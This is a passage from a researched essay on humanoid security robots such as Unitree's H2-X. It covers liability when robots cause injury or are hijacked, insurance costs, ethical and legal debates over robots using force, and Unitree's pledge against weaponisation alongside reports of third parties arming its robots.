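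The directive doesn't cover careless use of a robot that has no defect. Each country's own law governs claims for carelessness against the security company, the shopping centre and the operator. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Robots taken over by outsiders

An outsider who took control of a robot guard could use it to attack someone or send it away before a burglary. In 2025 security researchers reported flaws that could let someone nearby take complete control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. They said they had published their findings after Unitree stopped replying. Unitree then said it had fixed most of the flaws and would send out updates. The findings concerned older models, so they don't show that the H2-X has the same flaws, but a buyer should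 ask for an independent security test.

The intruder would be the obvious person to sue, but the victim may never find out who it was. The Penalties Law allows up to 15 days' detention for unlawfully controlling a computer system, even when the offence is too minor for a criminal trial.

Analogies in the Civil Code lead to different answers on whether the robot's owner should pay instead. If a thief steals a car and causes a crash, the thief is liable. If a dog bites someone because of a third person's fault, the victim can claim from the keeper, who can then try to recover the money from the third person. If someone illegally obtains an ultra-hazardous object and it causes harm, its owner shares liability unless the owner proves they took great care to prevent it from being obtained illegally.

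The dog rule would protect victims best, because they could claim compensation without finding the intruder. The rule for ultra-hazardous objects would give owners a stronger reason to install updates and control access, because careful owners would not be liable. Either seems fairer than the stolen-car rule, since an owner can do much more than the victim to keep intruders out.

The maker's liability would depend heavily on what it knew. A Chinese manufacturer that discovers a defect after selling a product must act promptly, for example by warning customers, stopping sales or recalling the product. If it acts too late or ineffectively, it is also liable for the additional harm. A manufacturer that knowingly sells a defective product, or fails to take these steps, can face a claim for punitive damages if someone dies or is seriously injured.

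Once researchers have reported a flaw to the maker, the maker can hardly claim it didn't know. If the maker releases an update that fixes the flaw, some of the blame could shift to an owner who fails to install it, but announcing an update before customers can get it would not shift any blame.

In the EU, poor cybersecurity can make a robot defective, and the maker can't reduce a victim's compensation on the grounds that a hacker also contributed to the injury. The maker remains responsible for defects caused by missing security updates if providing them is within its control.

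### New rules and insurance

Chinese lawmakers revised the Penalties Law in June 2025, when humanoids were already appearing in public. The revised law has provisions on drones, dangerous dogs and electrified nets, but none on robots. The national humanoid standards that take effect in April 2027 may help courts judge whether a robot performed properly, but they don't determine who pays for an injury.

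China's rules for cars show how a compulsory insurance scheme might work. After a crash, compulsory insurance pays first, then any commercial policy, and then the person at fault. A public fund can cover emergency treatment and funeral costs when a hit-and-run driver can't be found. The Civil Code has no equivalent for robots, so compensation for someone injured by a robot guard may depend on whether its owner chose to buy insurance or can afford to pay.

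Chinese insurers began selling policies for humanoids in 2025. Some cover both damage to the robot and injuries to other people. These policies are hard to price because there are so few past claims. If 1,000 robot guards caused two injuries a year like the broken arm, claims would average 120 yuan per robot, but if they caused 20, the average would be 1,200 yuan. Insurers can't easily tell which figure is closer, so they have reason to charge for the higher one.

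At 1,200 yuan per robot, insuring the two robots needed for one post would add about 0.3 yuan an hour. This is small compared with the cost of the robots, but it would use up about a third of the saving estimated earlier for one supervisor per ten posts.

A buyer also has to check what the policy excludes. Liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate injury, and an insurer could argue that a hold approved by an operator was deliberate. Some policies exclude cyberattacks as well. A policy written for dance shows might not cover guard work, so the buyer should have the insurer agree in writing to cover it before the robot touches anyone.

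## Whether robots should use force on people

If lawmakers let an operator steer a robot between an attacker and a victim, they could also let the robot step in by itself. Most people who have written about whether to allow this were discussing the police or the army. Private robot guards raise the same moral questions, but their buyers face fewer public controls.

### The case for a robot defender

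*A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* (Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) starts with the fatal stabbing of Kitty Genovese in a residential area in 1964. The attack lasted half an hour, and neighbours missed, misread or ignored her cries. Anyone who went out to help would have risked their own life. A robot already working in the building could have taken the blows instead, because its owner could repair or replace it. It would also have been on duty in the early hours, when no guard was there.

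Supporters of autonomous weapons make a similar argument about war, which Wood summarises in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. They argue that because robots don't need to protect themselves, the robots can take more risks to protect innocent people and gather more information before using deadly force.

Cooney and colleagues would allow a robot to use force only if an attack is under way or about to start, nothing short of force can stop it, and stepping in is likely to do less harm than staying out. The robot must also be good enough at understanding the scene and stopping the attacker, which they accept most current robots probably aren't. They imagine a robot caretaker for a building, with a stable base and a neutral appearance, that pushes the attacker away and holds him until the police take over its controls. The H2-X differs from this design in ways that matter for safety, since it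 balances on two legs and its maker advertises its kicks.

They also compare the problem with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The person who dies if the vehicle turns has done nothing wrong, whereas an attacker has created the danger. That makes intervening easier to justify, but only if the robot identifies the attacker correctly. Cooney and colleagues list confusing the attacker with the victim among the possible mistakes, and the video models that Baker and colleagues tested often confused the two.

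The same researchers surveyed public opinion using eight short animations in which a defender stops an attack. They asked people to rate how acceptable the defender's actions were from 1 to 7, and received valid answers from 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. Respondents were most comfortable with a humanoid that pushed or disarmed someone making a deadly attack. They were least comfortable with a self-driving car as the defender, or with a robot that used lethal force. The only average rating below neutral was for the car in Japan. Japanese respondents preferred a human defender to a robot, while Americans showed no significant preference.

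These results suggest that many people don't object to robot defenders in principle. But the robot in the animations always picked the real attacker, so participants never saw it hurt a bystander by mistake. The researchers also didn't survey anyone in China, where the H2-X would probably go on sale first.

A robot would also record what happened, which could show whether its force was justified. Cooney and colleagues warn that a victim may feel ashamed that others can watch the attack, or may look less carefully at the attacker because the robot seems to be recording him. The robot's owner also controls the recording, and the family of the girl kicked by a robot in Xiangyang said nobody had given them its logs. A fixed camera can record an attack without being able to hurt anyone, so the recording is no reason to let a robot use force.

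### Force without fear

American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done, and they allow for split-second decisions under stress. Joh (2016) argues in *Policing Police Robots* that this standard doesn't transfer easily to machines, which feel no fear or anger. She asks whether the law should therefore let robots use force in fewer situations than people. A stricter rule would be one of the clearest benefits of robot guards.

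Peter Asaro, a scholar of robot ethics at the New School in New York, points out in Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots* that police officers who kill almost always say they were defending themselves, "but a robot has no right to self-defense". This is a convincing objection to a robot that hits people to save itself. It doesn't settle whether the robot in Unitree's knife scene should use force to protect a woman, because the law generally lets people defend others too.

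Joh leaves open whether a robot might use proportionate, nonlethal force to avoid being destroyed, perhaps with a human's approval. That exception would be risky for a private security robot, because people will shove, grab and kick it, and its owner could describe almost any of that as an attempt to destroy an expensive machine.

The best evidence that machines can calm a confrontation comes from cases in which they hurt nobody. Police in Chula Vista, California, send camera drones to emergency calls. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) describes one drone operator who saw that the "gun" a man was reportedly waving was a lighter, and told the officers on their way to him. Operators resolved nearly a quarter of calls without sending officers. In 2016, sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County used a robot to take a gun from a barricaded suspect. Cooney and colleagues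 report that in 2019 police used a robot to bring a barricaded arsonist a phone for negotiations and a vape pen he had asked for.

These are selected successes, but they show that a robot can give the police information, time or a way to reach someone without putting an officer in danger. A robot guard could do all of this even if its owner forbade it to strike or hold anyone.

### The killing in Dallas

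American police first deliberately killed someone with a robot in July 2016. Micah Johnson had shot dead five police officers in Dallas and wounded several more. After negotiations broke down, the police fixed a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, to a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him and set off the charge. The police chief, David Brown, said they "saw no other option".

According to a commentary from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, the use of the robot raised no special legal problem because a person controlled it throughout. Responsibility was therefore the same as if that person had placed the bomb by hand or fired a sniper's rifle, and the accountability problems of autonomous weapons, where software chooses the target, did not arise.

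A writer on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, objected that the operator was out of danger and under no pressure to shoot first, and that a robot that can carry a bomb can usually carry tear gas or a stun grenade. The police could reply that gas might have failed and that Johnson was still a threat to anyone in range. Even so, the case shows that a robot's lack of fear doesn't guarantee restraint, since the people controlling it chose to kill even though they had more time and distance than officers in a gunfight.

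### Judging a person from a distance

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016), Asaro uses the term "deadly design problem" for the choice between designing robots to use violence and ruling it out altogether. He accepts that engineers might teach a robot to recognise raised hands, but thinks the rest of the law on force would be far harder to build in, because it depends on subtle judgements about a situation. He therefore asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force on people.

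The H2-X's kicks are the kind of ability that worried him, while standing in a doorway plainly isn't. Holding someone's wrist is harder to classify because it may start gently and become violent when the person struggles. A company therefore could not avoid his objection just by calling its robot nonlethal.

In *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, Asaro extends the difficulty to people who need special care during an encounter, including children, pregnant women, deaf people and people with a mental illness. A human guard may notice that a man who ignores an order is wearing a hearing aid, but may also miss it or not care, so robots should be compared with guards as they actually behave. Still, a guard who realises his mistake can stop and apologise, while a robot can do so only if someone foresaw the problem.

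A remote operator restores some human judgement, though perhaps not enough. Isaacs and colleagues warn that people may use force more readily against a figure on a screen than against someone in front of them, and quote a military drone pilot who compared his job to a video game. If several people share the decision, each may also feel less responsible for it. But a group in a quiet room may think more clearly than one frightened officer. Isaacs and colleagues call for more research on this.

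Joh adds that human approval means little if the operator can't tell why the software proposed using force. A picture of the man's hand would let the operator judge whether he is a threat, instead of having to decide whether to trust an alert reading "attacker, 94 percent."

### Cheaper force and repeated mistakes

Fear and the risks of injury and punishment discourage people from using force. A robot removes the fear and the risk of injury for its owner. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2016) predicted in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* that police would overuse armed robots as the robots became cheaper and made force easier and less risky.

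Asaro supports this prediction with the history of American SWAT teams. Police created these heavily armed units to respond to bank robberies and armed riots, but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. A robot bought to stop knife attacks could similarly end up removing rough sleepers or teenagers who won't leave a shopping centre. Those encounters are far more common than stabbings, and an owner who has paid for the robot may want to use it.

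Cooney and colleagues suggest that potential victims might also change their behaviour. Violent crime rose after some American states expanded the right to stand one's ground instead of retreating, though the laws may not have caused all of the increase. People who expect a robot to protect them might likewise be slower to run away.

The record so far is less alarming than Stanley feared. Isaacs and colleagues found that police still rarely used robots to apply force in 2023, seven years after Dallas. Cost and technical limits probably explain part of this, and public opposition explains some of the rest. Shopping centre owners don't answer to voters, so they may not show the same restraint.

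A faulty update could also spread one mistake to many robots, whereas a guard who takes a blind person's white cane for a weapon endangers only the people at his own post. If an update caused 10,000 robots to make that mistake, and each met one person with a cane every week, they would wrongly flag more than 1,400 people a day. Trying the update on 100 robots first would cut this to about 14 a day.

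Such errors may also repeatedly affect the same people. Asaro gives the example of automatic taps that don't detect dark-skinned hands. He also warns that if robots were sent where police had recorded the most incidents, they would record more incidents there, which would seem to justify sending even more robots.

The best reply is that companies can correct robots faster than people. One good update could reach all 10,000 robots overnight, while retraining as many guards would take months and might not change their habits. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that robots with less discretion could treat people more equally, for example by stopping every driver who breaks a traffic rule or none of them. Both advantages depend on finding the robots' errors. A company that keeps its false alarms secret, or never hears from the people its robots seized, won't know what to correct.

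### San Francisco's vote and the laws on armed robots

In November 2022, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors considered a proposal to let police use lethal force with robots under human control. Paul Scharre, who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, said that soldiers use robots to kill an enemy, but killing should not be the purpose of a police force (Shapiro and Scott, 2022, *San Francisco Considers Allowing Law Enforcement Robots to Use Lethal Force*).

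The board approved the proposal, then reversed its decision in early December after a public backlash. Police in nearby Oakland had dropped a similar request in October. Axon, which makes Tasers, had also announced a Taser-carrying drone meant to stop mass shootings that year, then paused the project.

San Francisco's supervisors had to vote in public, so they could change their minds before anyone was hurt. In Dallas, the police improvised during a standoff, and the national debate came afterwards. A private company that buys robot guards can decide, without the public knowing, whether they may use force.

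There are few legal limits on armed robots. Isaacs and colleagues called American regulation "anemic" in 2023. A New York lawmaker has proposed banning the police from using armed robots, according to Stanford CIS. Joh prefers national rules and suggests that the federal government could fund police robots only for departments that first adopt guidelines on deadly force. In China, the public-order law that took effect in January 2026 has no provisions on robots.

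Without waiting for such rules, Chinese companies showed humanoid robots for riot control and law enforcement at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), an automatically generated summary.

Even a strict ban on armed police robots would not cover the H2-X, which carries no weapon and isn't only for the police. To cover robots like it, lawmakers would have to regulate what a robot may physically do to a person, whoever owns it and whether or not it carries a weapon. For example, they could let private robots block someone's way, ban them from striking anyone, and let them hold someone only with a human's approval.

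### The 2022 pledge against weaponised robots

In October 2022, Unitree and four other robot makers joined Boston Dynamics in signing its *Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*. The companies pledged that they "will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and would not support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible". They did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws.

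The signatories didn't define "weaponize", but they wrote about "adding weapons" to robots and "the attachment of weaponry". Nobody has reported a weapon on the H2-X, so on the ordinary reading Unitree has kept to the wording of the pledge. A critic could argue that the pledge also covers software, and that software for kicking in car doors turns the robot's body into a weapon. That reading is too broad, because it would also count every humanoid that performs kung fu on stage as weaponized.

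It is less clear whether the H2-X respects the spirit of the pledge. The companies feared that people would use robots "to threaten, harm, or intimidate others" and damage public trust. Landymore observed that the H2-X video implies the robot's violent abilities are no longer only for show. Unitree can fairly reply that shielding a woman from a knife is protection, and lifting a car off someone is plainly consistent with the letter. The punches and kicks are harder to defend because they advertise the robot's ability to hurt people, and Unitree has not explained when the robot would use force or how it would stop.

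The pledge may also have a loophole. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted by Fortune (2022), noted that the pledge appeared to cover only general-purpose robots and related software, so a company could argue that it doesn't apply to a robot built solely as a guard. Unitree would struggle to make that argument about the H2-X, which it also presents as a rescue robot. Because the pledge is voluntary, a customer or victim probably couldn't enforce it even if it did apply.

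Since signing the pledge, Unitree has repeatedly said that it makes civilian products. It said the same before signing, when Russian media showed one of its Go1 robot dogs with a rocket launcher. The company told the South China Morning Post that it hadn't known about this use, and blamed resellers.

More armed robots followed. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks, reported that a Chinese military video from April 2025 showed a Unitree Go2 robot dog firing a rifle. Three months later, two Unitree dogs carried a rifle and a rocket launcher in a training exercise at a college in Chongqing. According to ThreatBeat, Unitree said in August 2025 that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. It used the word "civilian" again in January 2026, in a statement correcting sales figures for its humanoids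 (Unitree, 2026).

The Pentagon nevertheless added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, Martina reported. The listing limits the American military's use of Unitree's technology but is not a sanction.

Unitree's explanation is plausible, since buyers can arm a robot dog without its maker's help. American marines did so in November 2023, when they tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher. Kharon also found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work or military manufacturing. This raises doubts about how thoroughly Unitree reviews its customers' plans, though it doesn't prove that the company knew of any weapons. A buyer could put a baton in an H2-X's hand far more easily than the marines could mount a rocket launcher. Unitree also can't promise much about how a resold H2-X will be used if it can't trace resold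 robot dogs.

Unitree set no comparable limit on force in its launch statements for the H2-X. It asked for safe and friendly use, which leaves the owner to decide whether the robot should use force.

### An obedient guard and its owner

On 27 October 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) published an opinion column by 斯马克机器人版 about what owners might want. The columnist argues that the wealthy already have people to wash their dishes but lack a guard who can never resign, steal or change sides.

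The column retells a story from *Survival of the Richest*, a book by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. Five rich investors invited him to talk about the future of technology, and one asked how to keep authority over his guards after a catastrophe. The group discussed locking up the food supply, making the guards wear disciplinary collars and building robots to replace them. In the columnist's view, locks and collars only make betrayal riskier for the guards, while replacing them with robots removes the possibility.

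The columnist draws a political argument from this. Modern states have gradually taken the right to use violence out of private hands by disbanding private armies, banning duels and restricting guns. The rich can still buy walls, alarms and bodyguards. But a bodyguard is licensed, faces legal limits and punishment, and has professional ethics that an employer can't control. A machine that uses force on command would give private owners back what the columnist calls "active" striking power.

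The column's strongest point is about conscience. A human guard can refuse to beat someone, warn the victim or testify against the employer. That risk makes an owner more cautious, even if guards rarely do any of these things. A manufacturer could replace some of this protection by building in refusals the owner can't remove and keeping logs the owner can't delete.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Owners of robots remain subject to the laws on injury and detention, and people have long kept guard dogs, which also use force for private owners. Using a robot doesn't rule out betrayal either, because someone who exploits a security flaw can take it over, and a manufacturer that controls its updates may be able to change what it does. An owner who replaces a guard he knows with a robot would therefore be trusting engineers he has never met.

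The columnist also predicts that rich buyers will shape the whole industry, because manufacturers design the next model around what early customers want. With cars and phones, everyone else just waited a few years for much the same product. But the columnist argues that the rich want humanoids that can fight, while the public wants ones that can work.

One conversation with five investors and some Reddit comments are weak evidence of what buyers want. Sales figures suggest they want something else, since most humanoids still go to research, shows and data collection. The security robots in Xiamen also leave confrontations to people. Demand for robots that fight could still grow once a company offers one, but it hasn't shaped the market so far.

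Supporters of robot guards expect cheap machines to make protection more widely available. Some users quoted by Global Times hoped one humanoid would be enough to watch a house. But the standard H2 lists for about 208,000 yuan, nearly four years' pay for a Chinese security guard, so few households could buy one.

Guarding one gate around the clock with people costs about 233,000 yuan a year, or 1,165 yuan per flat if 200 flats share the cost. On the earlier assumptions, two robots at the gate and one supervisor for every ten gates would cost almost the same, at 1,130 yuan per flat. If the price of the robots and their repairs halved, the cost would fall to about 630 yuan, and some estates that can't afford a guard could pay for a watched gate. They would get most of that benefit even if the robots never touched anyone.

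Cooney and colleagues worry that owners of defensive robots would come disproportionately from richer groups. Joh worries that districts where police send large numbers of robots could feel occupied. Wealthy residents would choose their robots and set the rules for them, while people in poorer areas might live among robots that someone else had chosen. Cheaper robots would narrow that gap only if the people living beside them could also decide what force, if any, the robots may use.
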